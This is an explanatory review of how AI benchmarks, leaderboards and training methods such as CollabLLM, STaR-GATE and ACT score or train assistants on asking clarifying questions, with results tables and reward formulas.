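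Their paper is about made-up facts, but it lists requests for clarification among the replies that get no credit. In the football example, asking which sport the user means would therefore score lower than a guess, even though it was more useful to the user.

The argument is weaker for asking than for abstaining. Benchmark designers generally try to write complete questions, and a model that asks for clarification of a complete question deserves no credit. The scoring does harm only if the habit of guessing carries over to incomplete requests, and Kalai and colleagues don't test whether it does. Their theory also excludes ambiguity, because it defines errors by the prompt and reply alone. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, that isn't an error under the theory.

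Their proposed remedy would discourage guessing, but it probably wouldn't reward asking any more than giving up. They want each test question to state how confident the model should be before it answers, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is that threshold. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) If 60% of users mean soccer, the soccer answer would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, while "I don't know" would earn 0. A clarifying question would presumably also earn 0, because the test stops before the user can reply.

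### AI judges and scripted conversations

AlpacaEval uses a judge model instead of an answer key. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), a model responds to 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each reply with one from a baseline model. The model's score is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers its reply.

A few questions could noticeably lower that score. If a model asked for clarification on 40 of the instructions, and each question had a 10% chance of being judged the better reply where a guess would have had 50%, the model's overall score would fall by 2 percentage points. Those chances are invented, and a judge might rate a question more highly if it was plainly needed. The original version also did not correct for length, because its designers had found that people had similar biases. Correcting for length stops a question from losing just because it is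 short, but the judge still compares it with a complete answer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 tasks in eight categories, such as writing and maths. Each task has two user messages that the designers wrote in advance. If a model responds to the first with a question, the second won't answer it. The second message might even be a request to shorten an essay that the model hasn't written, so asking one question could lower its score on both turns.

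Laban and Hayashi call many multi-turn tests episodic, meaning that each message sets a subtask that can be graded separately. A user might ask for a summary of an article, then a translation of the summary, then a title. Each request is complete when it arrives, so the model never has to decide whether it knows enough to answer, and no later message reveals that an earlier answer relied on a wrong guess. Laban and Hayashi's translation task, which caused no drop in performance, works the same way. In MultiChallenge, the last reply depends on earlier messages, but the conversation up to that point is already written, so the model can't ask anything before then.

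### What Arena voters see

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where people send a message to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Voters write the requests themselves, so unlike most paid raters, they know what they meant. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that voters who can't choose after the first replies can keep chatting until they can pick a winner. If a model asks a clarifying question, a voter could therefore answer it and see whether the next reply is better before voting.

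In practice, most people vote after a single exchange. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, 82% of the first votes that people cast in a session on the site's new version followed a single exchange. So did 73% of the votes in a set of 7,000 comparisons of search assistants, according to *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025).

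About 30% of all votes come from people who have already voted and then continued the same conversation. With these votes included, a little under 60% of votes follow a single exchange.

A model that asks a question gains little if the user continues after voting, because the site then picks a new pair of models and gives both of them the winning reply as context. If a model wins by asking which sport the user means, the user's answer will usually go to other models. If the user continues before voting, the next message presumably goes to both models, so the one that guessed also learns which sport the user meant.

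Voters also tend to choose longer replies. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran the site, added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula behind the rankings. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while none of the three formatting features, such as the number of lists, exceeded 0.031. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time, all else being equal.

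Correcting the rankings for length and formatting moved Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th and Grok-2-mini down from 6th to 18th. LMSYS cautions that the data are observational and that longer replies may also be better.

A preference for length should count against clarifying questions, which are usually very short. But Movva and colleagues found no clear preference for or against questions themselves in Arena votes. So the votes give models some incentive to write more, but almost none to stop asking questions.

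Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Those rankings could reflect both the voters' biases and the reward models' own, such as a tendency to score responses lower for expressing uncertainty.

### Do developers train towards these scores?

At least one developer has tuned a model for Arena. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's entry, a version of Llama 4 Maverick, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog). LMArena also shares 20% of its data with model providers to help them improve their models. AlpacaEval started as a tool for developing the Alpaca model and later became a public leaderboard.

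The claim that benchmarks and leaderboards make assistants ask fewer questions is an inference. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the Llama 4 comparisons, so researchers could count how often the customized model asked for clarification and compare that with the public version, but no one seems to have published such a count. Kalai and colleagues also argue from incentives. They show that guessing gets the best score, but they don't show how much pursuing benchmark scores has changed developers' models.

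The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the training reward is the same kind of right-or-wrong check that a benchmark uses. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* found that such training can encourage guessing. This can happen even if a developer doesn't care about leaderboards.

### Giving credit for a good question

Several tests besides CLAMBER now measure clarification directly. InfoQuest and ClarifyMT-Bench hide information from the model and simulate the user's replies. *One More Turn, Less Regret*, from July 2026, goes further by measuring the burden of the whole conversation, including the questions.

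The RegretBench benchmark contains 6,664 ambiguous requests, such as one for the main actors in *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. Each request comes with a hidden list of possible meanings. The benchmark excludes requests with one dominant meaning, such as a question about what Neymar is known for, and those whose ambiguity isn't apparent from the wording.

For each conversation, the user has one of the meanings in mind, and every meaning is equally likely. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words, and GPT-5 Nano writes the user's replies. The system matches each question to a detail that separates the meanings, such as the film's year, or marks the question as unsupported if there is no match. The model's reward is

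R = U − C − P

- U is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 if it doesn't.
- C is the interaction cost, a fixed charge for every token the assistant writes. Long questions therefore cost more than short ones.
- P is the total of the penalties. The model incurs them for unsupported questions, for asking again once the meaning is clear, and for failing to commit to an answer within the limit. It also incurs them when the user's reply is uncertain, contradictory or off-topic.

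Regret compares this reward with that of a reference planner, a program that chooses its questions using the hidden list of meanings:

regret = R(planner) − R(model)

Some requests gain more from clarification than others, so the researchers also divide regret by the planner's lead over the best immediate answer. This normalised regret is 0 for a model that matches the planner and 1 for one that does no better than answering immediately. The published figures imply average rewards of nearly 1.0 for the planner and about 0.4 for the best immediate answer, so a model with a reward of 0.7 would have a normalised regret of about 0.5.

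These are the results for six of the models on factual questions with a cooperative user:

| Model | Right meaning | Questions asked | Cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (no reasoning) | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
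| GPT-5 Mini | 77.4% | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

(K2-Think's parts add up to −4.32, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

A model can be accurate and still be poor at deciding when and what to ask. Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about as often as GPT-4.1, and a leaderboard that counted only right answers would have ranked it slightly higher. But it asked nearly twice as many questions, and more of them were useless or unnecessary. Its reward was a third lower, barely better than the reward for answering at once.

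K2-Think's score reflects its question-asking less than it seems to, because most of its loss came from how much it wrote. It asked three times as many questions as Gemini, but its cost was 33 times as high. If its cost per question had matched Gemini's, its reward would have been roughly −0.1, which is still poor.

Even the best models gained less than half of what they could have from clarification. But the planner's near-perfect average suggests that asking questions barely lowers its score, so a model that has to write its questions out could never quite match it.

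Less helpful users made the task harder. Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward fell from 0.57 with a cooperative user to 0.43 with a vague one and 0.40 with one who sometimes contradicted themselves. Product recommendations were harder still. Even the best of the three models tested, Llama 4 Maverick, had a normalised regret of 0.99, so asking questions first was barely better than recommending a product immediately. Advising models in the prompt on when to ask raised rewards on the factual questions by only 0.01 to 0.02.

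GPT-4.1 asked more than one question per request on RegretBench, but it almost never asked for clarification in Su and Cardie's test, whose instructions were to answer directly. RegretBench appears to have the model label each turn as a question or an answer, which makes asking an obvious option. A very low rate of asking on one test may therefore reflect the test's instructions as much as the model's habits.

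RegretBench probably makes asking look more valuable than it usually is. Real requests often have one likely meaning, but the benchmark's requests have several equally likely ones. Because every request is ambiguous, the benchmark also can't detect when a model asks unnecessary questions about clear ones. The researchers chose the charges and penalties, and they acknowledge that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. The scores also depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

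Arena's leaderboard for agents avoids that last problem by using real people's sessions. In the version Arena first described in 2026, users could approve or disapprove of every turn, but only their final verdict on a task counted. Other signals included whether praise outnumbered complaints, such as "you misunderstood entirely", and whether the agent successfully carried out corrections. An early question didn't lower the agent's score if the user liked the result, while a wrong guess could lower it on several signals. None of the five original signals directly penalized taking up the user's time, so asking too many questions would lower the score only if users got annoyed enough to complain or reject the work. Arena revised the signals in November 2026.

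### The developers' own rules

The developers' written rules tell models to ask when it matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, it says, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

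The February 2025 version also had a rule headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it as a guideline, the Spec's lowest level of authority. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* mentions no change to this advice. Anthropic likewise says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

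OpenAI calls the Spec a target for its models, not a claim that they already behave that way. The phrase "as appropriate" also leaves the model to judge how likely or how serious a mistake has to be before a question is worthwhile.

The rules conflict with standard benchmarks less than the scoring suggests. A model that asked only when appropriate would hardly ever ask on a test made up of complete questions, so it would lose few points. It would gain none either, so a developer who relied on those scores couldn't tell that the model had learned when to ask.

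## What happens when a reply is rated by where the conversation leads?

Models trained on how conversations turn out ask more useful questions and do somewhat better with simulated users. In the two main experiments, the gains over the best alternative were about 2 to 6 points out of 100. People who used one of the trained models rated it only slightly higher than the alternatives, and an independent team that repeated part of that experiment found almost no improvement.

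### Letting every user answer the question

The earlier method, from 2024, is the double-turn preference labelling of Zhang and colleagues. It starts with factual questions that several people have already answered, not always in the same way. Each different answer stands for a simulated user who wanted that answer. The labels then come from a short simulation:

1. The assistant writes six candidate clarifying questions.
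2. Each simulated user replies to each candidate.
3. A second model reads the original question, the clarifying question and the user's reply, and gives an answer.
4. The candidate's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

As a formula, the score is

(1/k) Σ match(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where k is the number of users, yᵢ is the answer that user i wanted, ŷᵢ is the answer that user i got, and match is 1 if they are the same and 0 if not. A direct answer gets a score in the same way, except that every user receives the same answer. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, because it saves the user a turn. DPO then trains the assistant on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies.

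Suppose five people ask who won the football final, and three of them mean soccer. Giving the soccer winner scores 0.6, because it is right for three of the five. Asking "Which sport do you mean?" scores 1 if the model can name both winners. If it can name only the soccer winner, asking also scores 0.6, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The labels therefore favour a question only when the model can use the reply.

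Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and compares the model's answers with those the users wanted. When a model asks a clarifying question first, an answer counts only if the model gives it to the user who wanted it.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
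| Always answers at once (best result) | 21.4 | 24.8 | 21.4 |
| Always asks first, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then DPO, labels from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then DPO, labels from outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking questions by outcome labels did 4 to 6 points better than ranking them with the single-turn reward model. This comparison can't show whether single-turn labels make a model ask questions less often.

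Besides reflecting later turns, the outcome labels depended on knowing which answers the users wanted, while the reward model was given only the text. A fairer test would give both raters the list of wanted answers and show the rest of the conversation to only one of them.

Looking ahead doesn't guarantee better labels, either. In a variant, the researchers ranked questions by the probability the model assigned to the right answers given the user's reply. Llama 2 scored 27.2 with those labels, slightly worse than with the single-turn reward model, though the other two models did better.

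Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with ambiguity. On the 788 questions with only one right answer, models that asked first and were trained on outcomes scored 12 to 15 points higher than models that answered at once, a gain at least as large as on the ambiguous questions. Their lead over the single-turn reward model was about 7 points on the clear questions and 2.5 to 5 on the ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear.

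A less flattering explanation is that the simulated users gave hints, since each had seen the answer it was supposed to want. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. For example, a real user who asks who won the final can say which sport they mean, but not whether the winners wore blue. A simulated user who has seen the answer can say whether they wore blue, so outcome labels would reward the model for asking a question that a real user couldn't answer.

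### Choosing whether to ask

Zhang and colleagues also used the same outcome labels to train models that could either ask or answer. The Llama 2 version asked questions in 56% of cases. Its choices agreed with the annotators' judgments of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from asking at random at the same rate. The Llama 3 and Gemma versions did little better, agreeing 54.0% and 54.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% and 52.1% expected by chance.

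Agreement with annotators may be the wrong standard, because the labels reward a clarifying question only when it leads to more right answers. The Llama 2 version did better on a measure closer to that goal, which counts answering directly as correct only if the question was clear and the model's answer would have been right. It correctly decided whether to answer directly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices.

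Even so, this judgment helped little. The Llama 2 version had an F1 score of 24.3 when it chose when to ask and 23.4 when it asked at random, while the model that always asked scored 32.8. F1 doesn't account for the user's time, so it favours constant questions, but a model with good judgment should still have lost less by skipping some of them.

### Simulating the next two turns

Wu and colleagues extended the idea from short factual answers to longer joint work. Their system, CollabLLM, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It scores a reply with what they call a multiturn-aware reward:

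MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)]

This is the reply's long-run value, where h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, f is the rest of the conversation and g is the user's goal. R*, the score for the whole conversation, has three parts:

R* = task score + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

- The task score measures the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests.
- Interactivity is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages with the user.
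- The last term penalises length. In coding and maths, λ is 0.0005, so each 1,000 tokens cost half a point, up to a maximum of one point. For documents, λ is a fifth of that.

To estimate the average, the system has GPT-4o-mini play a user who knows the goal but starts with vague requests. The system continues the conversation three times, for up to two more turns each time, and averages the scores.

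In an invented maths example, a clarifying question leads to the right answer in two of the three continuations, with an interactivity rating of 0.8 and an average of 600 tokens. It scores 0.67 for accuracy plus 0.8 for interactivity, minus 0.3 for length, which gives 1.17. An immediate answer leads to the right result in only one continuation, with a rating of 0.4 and an average of 900 tokens. It scores 0.33 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.28, so training would favour the question.

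Under the formula as written, a lively conversation that fails can score as high as a dull one that succeeds. The judge's instructions also allow the top interactivity rating only for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. CollabLLM therefore rewards questions directly as well as for their results, which makes it harder to tell how much of its behaviour comes from looking ahead.

### Results with simulated users

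Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4o play the assistant in 500 simulated conversations for each kind of task, and ranked several candidate replies at every turn by their multiturn-aware reward. One version learned by SFT to imitate the best replies, and another learned by DPO from pairs of better and worse ones. The other two came from training each of these further on its own simulated conversations, using PPO for the first and more DPO for the second.

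The tests covered writing a document like one of 100 articles from the website Medium, and solving 600 coding problems and 200 hard maths problems. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the finished document matches the original article.

| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Code passing tests (%) | Maths correct (%) | Interactivity on documents (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
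| Original model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 |
| SFT, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 |
| DPO on saved conversations | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| Then DPO on its own conversations | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% improvement in task performance, is the average relative gain of the last version over the model that was simply told to ask questions. The absolute gains were 1.8 points on documents, 2 on code and 4 on maths (eight more problems out of 200). Interactivity rose much more, but the researchers had trained the model to do well on much the same rating.

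Supervised fine-tuning did only slightly better than the prompt alone, so copying GPT-4o's best replies doesn't explain most of the gain. The trained models also wrote less. In maths, the last version used about 2,400 tokens per conversation, compared with 3,400 for the original model.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether a version trained on coding would ask for clarification at the right times when answering questions about short stories. It asked about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The gap between those two rates grew from 7 points to 25, so the model did learn something about when to ask, and more than Zhang and colleagues' models seem to have learned. But it also asked many unnecessary questions. Its accuracy averaged over both types of question was higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher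 on F1, which depends on how common each type is.

### Does looking ahead make the difference?

To find out, Wu and colleagues trained copies of the model on the document task with different rewards. Three rewards considered only the current reply:

- an AI judge's rating of how helpful it was
- the task score
- the task score combined with the interactivity and length terms

The other three copies used the full reward and looked one, two or three turns ahead. They wrote better documents in fewer tokens and were more interactive. Looking further ahead generally helped more, but the researchers chose two turns to balance quality against computation.

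This comparison comes close to a direct test of the case against single-turn training, because the copies differed only in their reward. It supports the claim that scoring replies in isolation produces a worse writing partner. However, it covers one task with a simulated user and measures interactivity rather than the number of questions. The task score is also easy to criticize, because a question gets no credit for lacking a document. Human raters could score questions higher.

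One coding example shows how the rewards can differ. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The first candidate reply gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The second asks what the user wants.

| Reward | Preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the reply alone | The code |
| Task score of the reply alone | Neither (both score zero) |
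| All three terms, reply alone | The question, slightly |
| All three terms, looking ahead | The question, strongly |

The helpfulness judge made the mistake that critics expect of single-turn raters, even though it had a description of what the user wanted. One example can't show how often this happens.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants did not know which assistant they had. They first made notes on their topic, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant. They rated the interaction every three exchanges, and at the end they rated the document and the interaction as a whole.

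| Result | Original model | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the document 8 or higher out of 10 | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document 9 or higher | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

The abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction, which matches the percentage-point gap in the second row and is not a rise in the average rating. Wu and colleagues give the differences in averages in a summary on Microsoft's website. Compared with the better of the other two assistants on each measure, CollabLLM scored 0.12 points higher out of 10 for the document and 0.14 higher for the interaction, and saved 129 seconds.

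The 17.6-point gap also has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large. This margin assumes groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the original model, which are consistent with the published percentages.

The study's instructions may also have helped CollabLLM. Participants were asked to answer the assistant's questions and share their notes gradually instead of pasting them in all at once, which favors an assistant that draws information out of people. Because everyone had to complete eight exchanges, the study couldn't show whether asking questions early lets people finish in fewer messages.

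CollabLLM saved people 10.4% of their time compared with the original model, and 15.6% compared with the model told to ask questions. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Another complained of having to repeat information, a common fault in assistants that ask many questions. Participants rated their own documents, which limits what the ratings can show. They also didn't use the ablation model trained on single-reply rewards, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from rewarding replies for their effect on later turns.

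### Repeating and extending the experiment

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran CollabLLM's official code on a different model, Gemma 3 4B. They also trained the same model on live conversations with a simulated user, rewarding it only for the final result.

| Training | Documents (BLEU) | Maths correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 |
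| CollabLLM (DPO on saved conversations) | 33.1 | 82.3 |
| Live conversations, simulated user following a prompt | 26.1 | 89.3 |
| Live conversations, specially trained simulated user | 34.6 | 91.5 |

CollabLLM's method made no difference in maths, and its gain on documents was within the variation between runs. This is disappointing but doesn't fully refute the method, because the team that repeated the work tested only the version trained on saved conversations and had a competing method to promote. Their Gemma model also started at 82% in maths, while Wu and colleagues' Llama model started at 11%, so Gemma had much less to gain from asking questions.

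Wang and colleagues blame the saved conversations, in which a model never has to deal with the consequences of its own replies. They prove that the total reward of the trained model can differ from that of the model that produced the conversations by at most

R_max × Σ (H − i)εᵢ

where R_max is the largest possible reward for a turn, H is the number of turns, i counts the turns from zero, and εᵢ is how much the two models' choices differ at turn i. In a five-turn conversation, a difference at the first turn counts five times and one at the last turn counts once. The formula only sets a ceiling on the damage. The third row of the table is a reminder that live practice can do harm as well, since documents got worse when the simulated user was a poor one.

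A live conversation normally produces one score at the end, which doesn't show which reply deserves the credit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second model to divide it up. If that model gives turn k a value of sₖ, the turn's share of the final reward is

exp(sₖ/η) / Σ exp(sⱼ/η)

where the sum covers every turn and η controls how evenly the credit spreads. In one maths conversation, the first reply, which dealt with an ambiguity, consistently got the largest share.

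Their tests used Qwen2.5-3B with simulated users, and included documents and maths problems drawn from the same sources as CollabLLM's. On documents, BLEU rose from 25.0 to 37.4 when every turn received the same final score, and to 44.8 when the second model divided the credit, so most of the gain came from rewarding the outcome alone. In maths, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.1% and then to 32.5%.

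However far ahead an assistant looks, clarifying questions are also limited because people may not know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't describe the tone until they have seen a few drafts. The researchers built simulated users whose preferences take shape only when the assistant asks about the right detail or shows a suitable example. CollabLLM helped these users discover fewer preferences than the original Llama model did, although its interactivity scores were higher throughout. On preference discovery, it scored 37.3 against Llama's 38.2 in creative writing and trailed by about three points in technical writing and drawing.

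DiscoverLLM rewards each reply for the number of preferences it uncovers. It doesn't simulate later turns, but a useful question can still score well because the reward depends on what the simulated user has realised. The trained model offers several options when the user seems unsure. In a study with 75 people, 84% of those using DiscoverLLM rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. If the study's three groups were equal in size, the difference is one person.

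In two other studies, people judged models trained on conversation-level rewards. In *CollabSciReM* (2026), experts rated the interaction with a model trained for scientific discussion above that with the original Llama 3.1 8B. It only matched a version trained on general rewards for accuracy and interaction, so the special scientific rewards didn't improve the interaction further. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of reward with 283 people. Training with a role-playing model as the simulated user produced no gain, with a 50.6% win rate against the untrained assistant. The win rate was 58.1% when the simulated user had learned from real chats.

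### What it costs

Single-turn training needs one score per reply, while Zhang and colleagues' method needs a message from each simulated user and an answer to each message. With four users, that adds eight messages for each candidate question. The messages are short, and each training run finished within 24 hours on eight A40 graphics processors, which is modest for AI research.

CollabLLM needs up to 12 extra messages for each candidate reply (three continuations of two turns, each with a user message and an assistant reply). An AI judge must then rate the results. With two candidates at every turn, the 2,303 turns of training data for documents would take up to about 55,000 extra messages, many of them containing long drafts. Wu and colleagues don't report the total computing time, so it can't be compared directly with that of the earlier method.

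Training on live conversations avoids simulating several continuations of every reply, but it needs many complete conversations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues used 32 processors and generated 32 conversations for each starting prompt. All these methods use simulation only during training. CollabLLM's shorter conversations are also cheaper to run, so a company with enough users could eventually recover the extra training cost.

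## Can models teach themselves to ask useful questions?

Models can learn to ask better questions by practising on simulated users and keeping the questions that helped. They rarely do this entirely by themselves, because most methods require the right answer, or information about which requests are ambiguous, to tell good questions from bad ones. The gains are clear on the tasks used for training, but there is much less evidence that the skill carries over to other tasks.

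Asking useful questions requires knowing when to ask, what to ask and how to use the reply. A training method can improve one of these skills without improving the others.

### Keeping the questions that helped

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, describe an early version of the idea. It uses three language models in different roles:

- The questioner, Mistral 7B, is the model in training. It gets a request, such as one for a pasta recipe, and asks up to three questions.
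- The role-player, Mixtral 8x7B, answers as a person with a hidden profile, such as a bistro owner in Brooklyn.
- The oracle, GPT-4, reads the profile and the request, and writes an ideal answer for that person.

For each pair of request and profile, the questioner holds ten conversations. The researchers measure the probability that the original Mistral model assigns to the oracle's answer after each conversation, and keep the conversation that gives the highest probability. They fine-tune the original model on the questions from the conversations they kept, and start the next round with the new version.

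After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's 72% of the time, although both models had asked questions first. The win rate was 65% when Mistral 7B played the user and at most 62% when Gemma 7B did. The trained model may have adapted to the model that played the user in training, or the smaller models may simply have been worse at playing a user. GPT-4 had also written the ideal answers, so its judgements may have favoured a model trained towards answers like its own.

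Training on the questions alone made the final answers worse, because the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on the oracle's answers also failed, because the oracle had seen the user's whole profile and the model learned to mention things the user had never told it. Training worked when each winning conversation ended with an answer from the previous round's model.

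Much of the improvement came from using the replies better. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell back to 50%. The method doesn't teach a model when to ask, because the researchers set the number of questions in advance.

The teacher may not need to be stronger than the student. With Llama 3 8B in all three roles, one round of training produced a 65% win rate, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the oracle.

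### How much a reply narrows things down

Many later methods reward a question for its information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty that the reply removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and the result is in bits. Suppose someone is thinking of one of eight equally likely animals, four of which are birds. The entropy is 3 bits. "Is it a bird?" always leaves four animals, or 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit. "Is it a penguin?" identifies the animal one time in eight but otherwise leaves seven animals, for an average gain of 0.54 bits. "Do you like animals?" gains nothing. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) uses this kind of reward to train a model to ask what a user wants in a scientific chart.

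Most requests don't come with a short list of possible meanings. But researchers usually know the right answer during training, so they can measure how much more probable the reply makes it:

gain = log P(right answer | with the reply) − log P(right answer | without it)

If the animal is a penguin, "Is it a bird?" raises its probability from 1/8 to 1/4, which is again a gain of 1 bit. A confusing exchange can lower the probability and get a negative score. STaR-GATE's filter also selects for the largest gain, because all ten conversations start from the same request and the one that ends with the highest probability has therefore gained the most.

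*CLAIM* (2026) estimates the gain from a clarifying question without using an answer key. It has several models answer a request before and after a simulated clarification, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The question that most reduces the spread of answers becomes training data. However, the models could all give the same wrong answer.

The value of a question also depends on what the model already knows. *StreamDuo* (2026) trains an AI video game commentator that can ask a research agent questions. It labels a moment as a good time to ask only if the answer would sufficiently raise the probability that this particular model assigns to a human commentator's next line. For example, a model that already recognises the hero gains nothing by asking who it is.

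### Learning when to ask

A model that never asks questions can't learn from a reward for good ones. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) therefore add a second reward to their method, CIGAsk. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request or fails to ask about an ambiguous one.

The main test uses questions about company accounts. In one, the user asked for a figure that the table gave for two years. An untrained model asked for "more context", and the user repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

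The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B with and without each reward. Answer scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the right answer.

| Rewards | Overall answer score | Score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 9% | 4% |
| With information gain | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17% | 4% |
| With the ambiguity reward | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76% | 17% |
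| With both | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87% | 26% |

The model learned when to ask mostly from the ambiguity reward and what to ask mostly from information gain. The figures come from one training run per version, and each version asked about a different set of requests, so small differences mean little. The best version still asked many unnecessary questions. If only 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, as in this dataset, about three in five of its questions were about requests that were already clear.

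CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model to calculate information gain. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, the overall answer score fell from 79.5 to 60.7. This suggests that a model should not score its own output, at least while training is changing how it scores.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, teach the same choice with as few as 50 conversations. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from examples labelled with the right move, which is either to ask or to answer. It pairs the reply in the dataset with one from Gemini that makes the opposite move. Training then updates these pairs:

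1. The model writes its own reply.
2. If it makes the wrong move, its reply becomes the losing half of the pair.
3. If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers.
4. The whole conversation becomes the winner if the answer is good enough, and the loser if it isn't.
5. DPO trains the model on the updated pair.

These are the results for Zephyr 7B after training on 50 conversations about company accounts:

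| Training | Choosing whether to ask (F1) | Answers after asking (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| DPO, stronger model's replies preferred to a weaker one's | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO on ask-or-answer pairs | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| With the model's own replies added | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| With simulated outcomes as well (full ACT) | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating the outcome hardly changed the model's choice of when to ask, but it raised the score after asking by 7 points. This supports the idea that a model needs practice using the replies to its own questions.

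ACT's advantage over SFT was smaller with more data. After 250 conversations, ACT scored 62.0 and SFT scored 56.7. The advantage also varied by task. On questions about short passages, ACT scored only 51–53 for choosing whether to ask, while a model that always answered would have scored about 47.

### Rewarding the wording of a question

An AI judge can also rate a question without checking whether the reply helps. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on 25,000 synthetic conversations about bookings, with ambiguities added. The model earned points for putting its reasoning and question in the right format and for asking questions that Claude Sonnet 4 rated well on qualities such as relevance and clarity, but not for completing the booking.

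Even so, the share of tasks completed with a simulated user rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Reinforcement learning may not explain much of this improvement, because DPO reached 45.7% using pairs in which the conversation with clarifying questions succeeded and the one without them failed.

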